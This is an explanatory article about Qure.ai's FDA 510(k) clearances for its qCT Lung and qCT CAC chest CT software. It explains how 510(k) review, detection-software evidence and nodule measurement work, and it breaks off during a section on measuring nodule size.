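# Qure.ai's FDA clearances for qCT Lung and qCT CAC

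## The announcement and the background to it

On 30 November 2026 Qure.ai, a medical imaging company from Mumbai, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared two of its programs for reading chest CT scans. qCT Lung finds and describes lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but sometimes cancerous. qCT CAC measures calcium in the arteries that feed the heart, a marker of heart disease risk. Both are 510(k) clearances, which let a company sell a device because the FDA has found it substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

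Qure.ai issued its press release, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), from New York and Chicago. Hall (2026) reported in *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* that the company was showing both programs that week at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) congress in Chicago, which ran from 29 November to 3 December.

### When the FDA decided

Qure.ai has tended to announce its clearances some weeks after receiving them. The FDA cleared qER-CTA, a program for suspected stroke, on 8 September 2025, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. Qure.ai announced the clearance 44 days later, on 22 October, in *Qure.ai continues pace of US growth with 19th FDA clearance* (2025). The FDA cleared qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray program, on 16 January 2026, and Qure.ai announced it 41 days later, on 26 February, in *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* (2026).

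No decision date has been found for qCT Lung or qCT CAC. *Qure.Ai Technologies*, an unofficial list of the company's FDA decisions, has nine entries from June 2020 to January 2026 but includes neither program. The best evidence is the company's running total of cleared "findings", its word for the separate abnormalities and measurements that its clearances cover. The total was 26 on 10 July 2026, according to *Qure.ai Strengthens North America Leadership Team to Accelerate U.S. Expansion* (2026), and 36 by 23 September, according to a milestone on the company's home page, *AI-Native Care Pathways*. That increase of ten matches qCT Lung's clearance, which covers ten findings in a single decision, as Pennic (2026) reported in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)*. So the FDA had probably cleared qCT Lung by late September, two months or more before the announcement.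 It probably cleared qCT CAC later, since the total then rose from 36 to 40. Both dates are guesses based on these totals, and an entry in the FDA's database would settle them.

### The company

Qure.ai registered as a company in Mumbai on 19 July 2016, according to Infyner's *Qure.Ai Technologies Private Limited*, a profile that draws on Indian company filings. Fractal Analytics, an Indian data analytics firm, reported in its 2023–24 accounts that it had controlled Qure.ai until April 2022, when Qure.ai brought in outside investors. Fractal still held 31.51% of the company in March 2026, according to Fractal's *Annual Return*, down from 37.39% in March 2023.

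The other backers are venture capital and health investors, including Lightspeed, HealthQuad, Novo Holdings and the drug company MSD. Qure.ai says on its US website, *Image To Intervention*, that it has raised $130 million. Its board includes people from Fractal, Novo Holdings, HealthQuad and the investment firm L Catterton, according to the company's *About us* page.

Qure.ai's programs whose names start with qXR read chest X-rays, those starting with qER read head scans, and those starting with qCT read chest CT scans. Another product, qTrack, tracks patients who need follow-up. qER was the first program the FDA cleared, in June 2020. Much of the company's work outside the United States concerns tuberculosis, for which a chest X-ray is a common screening test. Jani (2025) reported in *Qure.ai eyes govt healthcare tie-ups to scale up in India* that India accounts for less than 5% of revenue.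 Prashant Warier, the founder and chief executive, has called the United States one of the company's most important growth markets.

On its home page, Qure.ai claims more than 5,500 hospitals and clinics in 107 countries and more than 50 million patients "reached". "Reached" could include everyone whose image the software has processed, whether or not the result changed anything for them.

### What a chest CT shows

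A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles while the patient lies on a moving table. Detectors on the far side measure how much of each beam gets through, and a computer uses those measurements to reconstruct a stack of cross-sections, often several hundred for a chest. Each point in a cross-section has a number for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. On the screen, air is black, soft tissue is grey and bone is white.

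Healthy lung is mostly air, so it appears dark on a CT scan, and a nodule shows up as a paler spot. A nodule measures up to 30 mm across; doctors call anything larger a mass. Some nodules are left by old infections and others are small benign growths. Most never cause trouble, but doctors look for them because a minority are early lung cancers. Qure.ai's blog post *qCT Lung catching lung cancer early* cites data from England in which the chance of surviving at least a year falls from 90% at the earliest stage of lung cancer to 20% at the most advanced. The gap is real, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of early detection because survival is measured from the day of diagnosis. A patient diagnosed sooner will appear to live longer with the cancer even if treatment achieves nothing.

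The coronary arteries run over the surface of the heart and supply its muscle with blood. Fatty deposits can build up in their walls over decades, and calcium gathers in the deposits as they age. This calcium absorbs X-rays strongly, as bone does, so it appears on CT as white flecks along the artery, even without an injection of contrast dye. In general, the more coronary artery calcium there is, the more diseased the arteries are.

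One scan can show both because the heart lies between the lungs, so any CT that covers the lungs from top to bottom also includes the heart. A routine chest CT isn't timed to the heartbeat, however, and the heart's motion blurs small bright flecks in the image. Hospitals have therefore usually measured coronary calcium on a gated CT, a separate heart scan that is timed to the heartbeat. The separate scan exposes patients to more radiation, as AuntMinnie's *Zebra Medical wins FDA nod for CAC analysis software* noted when the FDA cleared HealthCCSng, a rival program that measures calcium on ordinary, non-gated scans. On those scans the calcium is an incidental finding, meaning it turns up on a scan ordered for another reason.

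Reading calcium from a routine chest CT is not new. Healio (2024) reported the clearance of an upgraded HealthCCSng that gives a numerical score and distinguishes zero from a low score.

### From the scanner to the report

When a doctor orders a chest CT for a reason unrelated to the heart, such as a persistent cough, the scanner sends the images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). From there, a copy can go to the analysis software automatically. The FDA summary for qXR-LN, Qure.ai's X-ray nodule program, reproduced by Innolitics, states that either the PACS or the imaging machine sends images to the program. Qure.ai advertises its CT products as fitting into the same hospital systems.

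qCT Lung then searches the lungs for nodules from 4 to 30 mm across. (The summary line above Hall's article has centimetres, which is a slip; a 30 cm nodule would fill the chest.) For each nodule it gives a diameter, a volume and a description under three headings. Texture is how dense the nodule looks. Spiculation means spikes radiating from the edge, a feature that raises suspicion of cancer. Calcification is calcium inside the nodule itself, which often points to an old scar and has nothing to do with the calcium in the heart's arteries.

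qCT CAC works from the same images and returns an overall calcium score. It also puts the patient in one of four risk groups and shows how much calcium lies in each of the main coronary arteries. It accepts dedicated heart scans as well as routine chest CTs.

The radiologist reads the scan alongside these results. Hall describes the software as "adjunctive", meaning that it adds to the radiologist's own judgement. If qCT Lung has marked two spots in the woman's lungs, the radiologist may agree that the first is a 7 mm nodule but see that the second is a blood vessel cut across by the image plane. The report to her doctor would then mention one nodule and, if the radiologist accepts the other program's result, a moderate amount of coronary calcium, though neither is necessarily the cause of her cough.

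The FDA cleared an earlier Qure.ai CT program for nodules, qCT LN Quant, in August 2024. According to Innolitics' *qCT LN Quant* entry, it analyses regions that the user selects, so a radiologist has to notice a nodule before the program can measure it. qCT Lung detects nodules as well, so it can find ones that a tired radiologist would have missed, but it can also produce false positives.

### How to measure accuracy

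Four terms describe how often such a program is right, and a made-up example of ten scans can define them. Experts agree that four scans contain a nodule and six do not. The program gives each scan a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a nodule is more likely. The scans with a nodule score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and those without one score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the program flags a scan.

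| Threshold | Scans with a nodule that the program flags | Scans without a nodule that the program flags | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 67% |

Sensitivity is the share of nodule-containing scans that the program flags, and specificity is the share of nodule-free scans that it does not flag. A false positive is a flagged scan that has no nodule. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 catches the fourth nodule but adds a second false positive. No threshold gets all ten scans right, because one nodule-free scan scored 0.70, higher than two of the scans with nodules. A sensitivity figure means little on its own, because any program can reach 100% by flagging every scan.

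The AUC ("area under the curve") allows a comparison that does not depend on the choice of threshold. Pairing each of the four scans that have a nodule with each of the six that do not gives 24 pairs. The scan with the nodule has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. A program that guessed at random would score about 0.5, and one that ranked every scan with a nodule above every scan without one would score 1.

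qXR-Detect reached an AUC of 0.893 (95% confidence interval 0.879 to 0.907) for suspicious regions in the lungs on chest X-rays, according to Innolitics' *qXR-Detect* entry. The figure comes from a standalone study, which tests the software alone against a reference answer. On a stricter measure, which gives credit only if the software also marks the right place, it reached 0.831.

A hospital can't work out from these numbers alone how many of its flags will be false, because that also depends on how common nodules are among its patients. If the ten-scan program ran at the 0.50 threshold on 1,000 scans, 100 of which contained a nodule, it would flag 75 of those 100 and a sixth of the other 900, which is 150. Two-thirds of its flags would be false, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

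A scan may contain several nodules, so researchers often calculate sensitivity per nodule and report the number of false marks per scan instead of specificity. Calcium scoring produces an amount, so researchers test how closely it agrees with an expert's measurement. Neither Pennic nor Hall reported any accuracy figures for qCT Lung or qCT CAC.

### What Qure.ai claims

Alongside the two clearances, Qure.ai claimed on 30 November that it had more than 40 FDA-cleared findings and was present at more than 250 US sites in over 20 health systems, as Pennic reported. Both figures depend on what the company counts as one finding and as one site. In the headline of its release, it also called its platform "the Industry's Most Comprehensive AI for Chest Care". Rivals are also pursuing breadth. In January 2026, the FDA cleared AI-CVD, which combines ten modules and takes heart, lung and liver measurements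 from a single CT scan, according to *FDA Clears AI Software for Opportunistic Multisystem Computed Tomography Screening* (Hall, 2026).

Qure.ai also pointed to billing codes under which US hospitals can report the software's use to Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65. The codes are 0721T and 0722T for the lung analysis and G0680 for the calcium analysis. Pennic added that payment still depends on the insurer's coverage and documentation rules.

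Warier made the most ambitious claim, that "our platform makes sure those findings reach a specialist", which goes well beyond reading images. The woman with the cough has a 7 mm nodule in her report, but whether she sees a lung specialist about it depends on her doctor, the hospital's referral system and her own willingness to go. Confirming Warier's claim would require a count of the patients who kept their specialist appointments, which accuracy figures for qCT Lung don't provide.

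## What FDA clearance means

The FDA cleared qCT Lung and qCT CAC under section 510(k) of US device law. This section requires a company to notify the agency before it sells a new device and to wait for its decision, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025).

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, accurate labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device and can include specific tests. Class III devices are those for which general and special controls would not give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness, or too little is known to tell whether they would.

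A new device is in class III by default. The FDA moves it to a lower class if it finds the device equivalent to one already in that class, so a 510(k) decision also determines which rules the company must follow, according to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). If the FDA finds no equivalence, the device stays in class III and the company needs another route to market.

### Other routes and labels

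Class III devices usually go through premarket approval. The company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, and comparing it with an existing product is not enough. Freenome, which makes a test for bowel cancer, filed for premarket approval on 1 August 2025, and the FDA (2026) wrote on 24 July 2026 that it had completed its review. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, an older defence of the 510(k) process, wrote that about 2% of the devices that need FDA review before sale go through premarket approval and 98% through 510(k).

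De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no existing equivalent to be compared with. The FDA judges such a device on its own evidence and, if satisfied, creates a new device type. According to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide, later products can then use that device as their predicate, the existing device to which a company compares its own.

Breakthrough designation gives a company closer contact with FDA reviewers and priority review for a device that may diagnose or treat a serious condition better than existing ones do, but it does not allow the company to sell the device. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the Australian radiology AI company Harrison.ai announced the designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The company still needs the FDA's permission to sell that software.

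A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a device meets European Union rules. For most diagnostic software, a notified body, which is an independent organisation appointed by a national government, must first assess the manufacturer's evidence and quality system. This assessment does not depend on a predicate. A CE mark does not give the manufacturer the right to sell the device in the United States.

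### From submission to decision letter

The best public example of the process from Qure.ai is qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray program that the FDA cleared on 16 January 2026. The FDA (2026) posted its decision letter and Qure.ai's summary of the evidence. The program highlights suspicious areas on an X-ray and assigns each to a category, such as lung, bone or hardware (e.g. pacemakers and tubes).

Qure.ai first chose a predicate: Chest-CAD, a program from Imagen Technologies that also highlights suspicious areas on chest X-rays. A predicate must have been legally on the market, but it doesn't have to still be on sale.

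FDA reviewers then compare the intended use of the two devices, based on their indications for use, which state what each device does, for which patients and for which users. Qure.ai's statement follows Chest-CAD's almost phrase for phrase. Both programs are for adults only, and both are "concurrent reading aids", meaning that the doctor sees the software's marks while reading the X-ray. The main difference is that Chest-CAD has a separate category for the heart. The FDA could not have found the two devices equivalent if their intended uses had been different.

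Reviewers next compare the devices' technology. If it differs, they ask whether the difference raises new questions about safety or effectiveness. They then check whether the company's test methods are acceptable and whether its data demonstrate equivalence, which are separate decisions in DiMe's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart*. In its comparison of qXR-Detect and Chest-CAD, Qure.ai describes both machine learning methods only as "deep learning", in which a many-layered network learns from examples. For qXR-Detect, these were about 2.5 million X-rays from the United States, the European Union, India, Vietnam and Brazil. Two deep learning networks can make quite different mistakes, so the case for equivalence depends mostly on the performance tests.

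In its clearance letter, the FDA told Qure.ai, "You may, therefore, market the device," but added that its finding did not mean the device complied with other federal requirements. The FDA does not inspect a company's premises before clearing a device. Qure.ai's submission was dated 24 June 2025, the FDA recorded receiving it on 8 December, and the decision came 206 days after the June date. The FDA gave no reason for the gap between the submission and receipt dates, but a hold while Qure.ai answered questions would explain it.

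### Cleared but not approved

In the same letter, the FDA pointed Qure.ai to section 807.97 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*. Under that section, a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company misbrands its device if it gives the impression that completing the 510(k) process amounts to official approval. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), by the law firm Goodwin, describes warning letters the FDA has sent companies about this and advises companies to check every line of their websites and marketing material.

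Qure.ai's 30 November announcement used the permitted term, "clearances", rather than "approvals". The difference matters for readers because the FDA evaluates an approved device on its own evidence, but a cleared device by comparison with one already legally on the market.

### Five kinds of imaging software

The tests a company has to run depend on what its software does. For the woman with a cough and a 7 mm nodule, a measuring program gives the nodule's size. A detection program (CADe) marks the spot on the image, and a diagnosis program (CADx) assesses a spot the radiologist has already found, for example by scoring how likely it is to be cancer. Some programs do both (CADe/x). A triage program moves her scan up the radiologist's list without marking the image. The FDA has a separate regulation for each kind of program in part 892 of its rules, and all of them are class II devices.

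| Regulation | What the software does | Main evidence that the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2050 | Processes and measures images | Accuracy of the measurements; usually no reader study |
| 892.2060 | Assesses a suspicious spot that the user has found (CADx) | Readers diagnose better with the software |
| 892.2070 | Marks suspicious areas (CADe) | Accuracy of the software alone, and better performance by readers who use it |
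| 892.2080 | Moves urgent scans up the list (triage) | Accuracy of the software alone, and effective triage, such as faster review of urgent scans |
| 892.2090 | Marks and assesses (CADe/x) | Accuracy of the software alone, and better detection and diagnosis by readers who use it |

The regulation for measuring software covers tasks as varied as outlining organs, aligning different scans and calculating quantities, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050*. The Code of Federal Regulations also has a newer regulation, 892.2055, for measuring software that uses machine learning and has a plan for future changes.

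Detection software must meet more specific requirements. Under the special controls for 892.2070, as reproduced by Innolitics, the company must show that the software improves readers' performance in its intended population. The test set must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different scanners, to estimate performance in each group. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail.

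qCT Lung finds nodules, so it probably falls under 892.2070 or 892.2090, in which case Qure.ai had to show that readers do better with it. qCT CAC measures calcium, which suggests 892.2050 or 892.2055. For that program, a comparison of its scores with experts' scores may have been enough.

### What satisfied the FDA for qXR-Detect

Qure.ai ran two studies of qXR-Detect. In the standalone study, most of the X-rays came from 40 US states, and the patients were aged 22 to over 85. Three experts outlined the suspicious areas, and their outlines served as the reference answer. Qure.ai's summary does not include the number of X-rays.

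The other was a reader study in which 18 doctors (radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors) each read 301 X-rays twice, once with the software's marks and once without. The two readings were at least 28 days apart, so that the doctors would be unlikely to remember the images. Half the X-rays had marks in the first session and the other half in the second, so that practice would not favour either condition.

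The main measure in the reader study was the weighted alternative free-response receiver operating characteristic (wAFROC), a stricter version of the AUC that counts only marks in the right place.

Suppose a reader looks at three X-rays. One has two suspicious areas, and the reader marks one with a confidence of 80 out of 100 and misses the other. The other two X-rays are normal, but the reader makes a false mark on one, with a confidence of 60, and none on the other. The wAFROC is calculated by comparing each suspicious area with the most confident false mark on each normal X-ray. A suspicious area scores 1 if its confidence is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ for a tie, including a tie between a missed area and an unmarked X-ray.

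The area marked at 80 scores 1 against both normal X-rays. The missed area scores 0 against the X-ray with the false mark and ½ against the unmarked one. The average is (1 + 1 + 0 + ½) ÷ 4, or 0.625. The ordinary AUC would be 1, because it doesn't include the missed area and the reader was more confident about the abnormal X-ray than about either normal one. "Weighted" means that each abnormal X-ray has the same total weight, so one with ten areas doesn't count ten times as much as one with a single area.

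| Category | Software alone, AUC | Software alone, wAFROC | Doctors without software, wAFROC | Doctors with software, wAFROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.893 | 0.831 | 0.727 | 0.791 |
| Pleura (lining of the lungs) | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Centre of the chest, including the heart | 0.891 | 0.867 | 0.686 | 0.777 |
| Bone | 0.879 | 0.821 | 0.712 | 0.813 |
| Hardware | 0.958 | 0.771 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
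| Other | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.833 |
| Overall | not given | 0.839 | 0.689 | 0.751 |

The doctors' overall wAFROC rose from 0.689 to 0.751, a gain of 0.061 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.090). Seventeen of the 18 improved overall, and all 18 improved at finding suspicious areas in the lungs.

With the software, the doctors also made fewer false marks, down from 41.8 to 33.0 per 100 X-rays. This is reassuring because a program that only prompted doctors to mark more would have raised that number. Sensitivity rose from 89% to 93% and specificity from 56% to 62%. Even with the software, the doctors flagged something on 38 of every 100 X-rays that had nothing suspicious on them.

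Qure.ai did not say how many of the study's 18 doctors were radiologists or report their results separately. An emergency physician probably gains more from the software than someone who reads chest X-rays all day, so the average may overstate the benefit for a radiology department. The summary also contains mistakes. For example, its text gives the doctors' AUC with the software as 0.8466, while its table correctly gives 0.8466 without the software and 0.8720 with it.

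### Changing the software after clearance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the company make certain changes without one. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. A significant change outside the plan still requires a new 510(k), and selling the changed device without one is illegal.

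Qure.ai's plan for qXR-Detect allows two changes. The company may retrain the existing network on new X-rays, particularly from parts of the United States that its data cover poorly. It may also replace the part of the network that extracts features from the image. That part is now a convolutional neural network, which builds up a picture from small neighbouring patches. The replacement would be a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the image directly.

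In both cases Qure.ai must compare the new version with the old one using criteria set beforehand, and performance must not get worse in any of the six categories. The new version can't add outputs or uses. The program also can't learn from patients during use, because Qure.ai locks each version before releasing it. Qure.ai tells users about each new version through the label and manual.

A hospital that buys qXR-Detect in 2027 may therefore run a network that none of the 18 doctors used. For the new network design, Qure.ai lists tests of the software alone, using measures such as AUC and sensitivity, and does not mention a new reader study. It has not published the pass marks for these tests. The RSNA (2026), a radiologists' society, still wants the FDA to make such plans compulsory, with added safeguards. It pointed out that software that never changes can also become less reliable as patients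 and scanners change.

### From clearance to benefit

Qure.ai concluded in its summary that the clinical tests "demonstrate that the device is safe and effective". Getting from a clearance to a benefit for patients takes four premises:

1. The predicate is safe and effective.
2. The new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.
3. The device will perform in hospitals as it did in the tests.
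4. Patients do better when doctors read their images more accurately.

The FDA's decision most directly concerns how Qure.ai's program compares with its predicate, Chest-CAD. Qure.ai's summary gives no performance figures for Chest-CAD, so readers can't tell which program is better.

Chest-CAD, the predicate, is itself a 510(k) device, so Imagen Technologies had to compare it with an earlier device, and such chains can be long. If each device is slightly worse than the last, by too little for a reviewer to object, the losses add up. This is less of a concern for detection software, because each company has to show that doctors do better with its program than without it. Qure.ai's reader study would still be valid even if Chest-CAD turned out to be useless. Measuring software usually has no such study, so the quality of its predicate matters more.

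Whether test results carry over to hospitals is much less certain. Companies usually test on archived images, and a hospital that uses the device may have different scanners and patients. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Windecker and colleagues in JAMA Network Open, in which many of the AI devices lacked robust testing across varied hospitals and populations. The analysis's title calls the devices "FDA-approved", a term that companies may not use for a clearance. The RSNA reported that many radiology practices find that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients. Using X-rays from 40 states partly addresses this criticism, but a study still differs from practice because the doctors know that no patient is waiting for the result.

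There is even less evidence that patients do better. The National Center for Health Research, a Washington think tank, pointed to detection software for mammograms, which hospitals adopted widely before anyone had shown that it helped patients. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms read with and without such software and found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers detected. Fenton and colleagues had earlier found that radiologists using it called back more women for further tests. It is a strong example, but it doesn't count against 510(k) in particular. The early mammography programs had gone through premarket approval, a stricter process, and their good test results still did not translate into better screening.

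Recalls are meant to catch problems that review misses, but they work better for some devices than others. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the medical supplier Medline recalled syringes in April 2026 with a part that could unwind during use. A nurse can see that happen, but when software misses a nodule, the scan looks just like one without a nodule unless the radiologist happens to spot it. The RSNA calls such failures "silent". A short list of recalls is therefore weak evidence that imaging software is working well.

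The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, defends the FDA's clearance process, arguing that it "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms" (quoted in Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). The FDA has produced some evidence for this. It looked at several years of clearances for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every submission on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). Many of the companies that made these submissions already had a clearance for similar software.

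Those holds show that the FDA does not clear submissions automatically. They can't show that the devices it eventually cleared help patients, and the FDA did not claim that they do. Given the evidence for qXR-Detect, its clearance is good reason to think that doctors read X-rays more accurately with the software under test conditions. Evidence that this improves patients' health has to come from outside the 510(k) process.

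### The attempt to exempt such software

The FDA disclosed the holds when it rejected a proposal to drop much of this review. In October 2025 Harrison.ai had asked the agency to let experienced companies sell new detection, diagnosis and triage software without a 510(k). A company with one earlier clearance for detection or diagnosis software would have qualified for all its future products of those kinds, but would have needed an earlier triage clearance to qualify for triage products. In return, companies would have had to monitor their software after sale, publish more about it and supply it only to sites with a training programme.

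Under those terms, the clearance for qXR-Detect would have counted towards an exemption for qCT Lung, even though one reads X-rays and the other CT scans.

Harrison.ai argued that current rules leave American doctors with narrower tools than their colleagues abroad. Companies often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance for a few tightly defined tasks, according to the petition, which Carey describes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Two other imaging AI companies, Lunit and Quibim, backed the proposal. According to Radiology Business, Lunit told the FDA that repeating the clearance process for every minor update or new type of lesion added cost and delay but did little for safety.

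The opponents included the RSNA, the Coalition for Health AI, the National Center for Health Research, the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging and RevealDx, a software company that had just won a clearance of its own. They mainly argued that success with one product is little evidence of success with the next. The RSNA wrote that a model that works on mammograms may fail on lung nodules because the patients, the images and the possible errors are all different.

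The American College of Radiology (2026) was more conditional, listing changes it would want if the FDA granted the exemption, including mandatory reporting of results to a national registry. It also warned that hospitals and practices would become responsible for checking the software, with no payment for the work. Small practices might lack the resources to do this and would have to rely on manufacturers' assurances. The public would also lose the 510(k) summaries, its main source of information about these devices.

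According to Carey, most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. Innolitics (2026), a consultancy, reviewed 20 of them and found six in favour, six against and eight in favour with conditions. The two counts cover different sets of comments, and a supporter with many conditions could easily be counted on either side.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before its 180-day deadline to reply. If it had missed the deadline, the petition would by law have succeeded automatically. Al-Faruque reported that the FDA argued the exemption was against the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it. One reason was that detection and diagnosis software need different tests, so experience with one is a poor guide to the other. The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice such software's errors. On a screening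 mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true mark from a false one without a biopsy.

The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans instead. Harrison.ai answered in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) that these plans do not solve what it considers the main problem, the evidence the FDA demands. It took the record of holds as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its expectations. Among other things, it wants standalone studies to serve as the main evidence in place of reader studies, which are slow and expensive. The American College of Radiology had suggested something similar for exempted devices, provided that only doctors qualified to read the images on their own would use them.

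qXR-Detect's results are a reason for caution about that idea. Judged by AUC, the software did best on hardware, at 0.958, and worst on bone, at 0.879. The doctors' gains went the other way: their wAFROC rose by 0.102 for bone, the largest gain in any category, and by only 0.010 for hardware. Doctors may need little help to see a pacemaker, and the software was also poor at marking exactly where hardware was. This is a single study with 18 readers, but anyone who had seen only the standalone AUC would have picked the wrong category as the one where the software helps most.

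## How qCT Lung finds, describes and measures lung nodules

Pennic and Hall give no 510(k) number or predicate for qCT Lung. The FDA's summary of the program, which should contain both along with the test results, does not appear to be public yet. Both articles report that the FDA cleared qCT Lung for diagnosis as well as detection, so it is much more likely to fall under regulation 892.2090, which covers software that marks and assesses, than under 892.2070, which covers software that only marks.

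For now, similar software with public summaries, including Qure.ai's qCT LN Quant, is the best guide to how qCT Lung works and how accurate it may be.

### Finding nodules

A CT scan is made up of small blocks called voxels, each with a number on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Healthy lung is around −850, and a solid nodule might be around 30.

A program that looks for nodules has to pick out small, bright, roughly round regions in dark lung. Blood vessels can look the same in a single slice, because they are as bright as solid nodules and a vessel that runs straight through the slice appears as a round spot. Radiologists tell the two apart by scrolling through the neighbouring slices, since a nodule disappears after a few slices while a vessel continues.

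A convolutional neural network can do something similar with filters, which are small sets of weights that it applies at every position in the scan. Suppose a filter takes a voxel's value and subtracts the average of its six neighbours (left, right, front, back, above and below). In plain lung, the result is 0. For a nodule one voxel wide, it is 30 − (−850) = 880. For a vertical vessel one voxel wide, the voxels above and below also have a value of 30, so the neighbours average −557 and the result is 587. A filter that used only a single slice would give 880 for both the nodule and the vessel.

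Real networks have many layers of filters. Later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so the network can respond to larger and less regular shapes, such as a nodule attached to the lining of the lung. Developers set the weights by training the network on scans in which radiologists have marked the nodules. They measure how far the network's output is from those marks, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many thousands of times. The trained network gives each candidate spot a score, and the software marks the spots that score above a threshold.

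Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, a detection program that the FDA cleared in May 2026, uses a convolutional network, according to Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*. Qure.ai said only that qCT LN Quant uses deep learning, and qCT Lung probably uses the same family of methods.

qCT Lung's range of 4 to 30 mm is wider than it sounds, since a 30 mm nodule has over 400 times the volume of a 4 mm one. The small end is harder. If the slices are 1.25 mm thick, a 4 mm nodule appears on three or four of them. If they are 5 mm thick, it may fall within a single slice, where the scanner averages it with the surrounding air and it looks fainter than it is. Fujifilm's program accepts only slices thinner than 3 mm. A hospital that stores thicker slices would need to know qCT Lung's limit before buying it.

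### Texture, spiculation and calcification

Once a program has found a nodule, it can cut out a small cube of the scan around the nodule and pass it to another part of the network. That part gives a probability for each possible label, for example 0.80 for solid, 0.15 for part-solid and 0.05 for ground-glass. It learns from other nodules that radiologists have labelled. Radiologists often disagree about these labels, particularly about whether an edge is spiculated, so a program's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels count as correct.

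The usual texture categories are solid, ground-glass and part-solid. A solid nodule hides the vessels behind it, a ground-glass nodule is a faint haze through which vessels remain visible, and a part-solid nodule has both kinds of area. Many ground-glass nodules are patches of inflammation that clear up within months, but one that persists may be a slow-growing cancer. Part-solid nodules that persist are more likely to be cancer than solid nodules of the same size, and the solid part is often where the tumour has begun to invade.

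Neither Pennic nor Hall lists the nodule textures that qCT Lung recognises, and similar programs differ in which ones they cover. Fujifilm's detects all three. eyonis LCS, from the French company Median Technologies, covers solid and part-solid nodules but not pure ground-glass ones, according to the company's *eyonisLCS1.1_K251474_510(k) Summary*.

Spiculation is a warning sign because a tumour can spread outwards along the lung's fine partitions and pull the surrounding tissue towards it, leaving spikes at the edge. Scars and some infections can also have spiky edges. Some cancers, including many that have spread from elsewhere in the body, have smooth edges, so a smooth edge doesn't prove that a nodule is harmless.

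Calcification usually points to an old scar rather than cancer, and calcium is easy to see because its Hounsfield values are much higher than those of soft tissue. According to an FDA summary, Optellum, a British company, excluded scans with only calcified nodules from the tests of its cancer-scoring program because doctors typically consider such nodules benign. Calcium that fills the nodule, sits at its centre or forms rings is reassuring, but a few specks to one side can occur in a cancer. If qCT Lung's output is only "calcified" or "not calcified", the radiologist still has to check where the calcium is.

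### Measuring diameter and volume

To measure a nodule, software first segments it by deciding whether each voxel belongs to the nodule. The nodule's volume is the number of voxels in it multiplied by the volume of one voxel. A round nodule of diameter *d* has a volume of π*d*³/6, so a 7 mm nodule has a volume of about 180 mm³. If each voxel measures 0.7 by 0.7 by 1.25 mm, that nodule contains only about 290 voxels.

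With so few voxels, small disagreements about the boundary have a large effect on the measured size. Moving the edge of a 7 mm nodule outwards by 0.35 mm, half the width of a voxel, increases the diameter by 10% and the volume by 33%. For a 4 mm nodule, the same shift increases the volume by 62%.

Qure.ai's earlier program, qCT LN Quant, measured only solid nodules of at least 6 mm on scans taken without contrast dye. The user placed two points on a nodule, the program drew a boundary, and the user could correct it. The program then reported the volume, the longest diameter on a slice and the longest diameter at right angles to that. Qure.ai warned against using it for patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, or with extensive granulomatous disease, in which the lungs contain many small lumps of inflamed tissue.

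The company tested it on 216 nodules from 118 scans of 104 patients, according to Innolitics' copy of the summary. Three radiologists independently outlined each nodule on every slice, and their outlines provided the reference measurements.

| Measurement | Median error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Long diameter | 11.1% | 9.5% to 12.5% |
| Short diameter | 14.3% | 14.0% to 16.7% |
| Volume | 20.7% | 17.3% to 22.4% |

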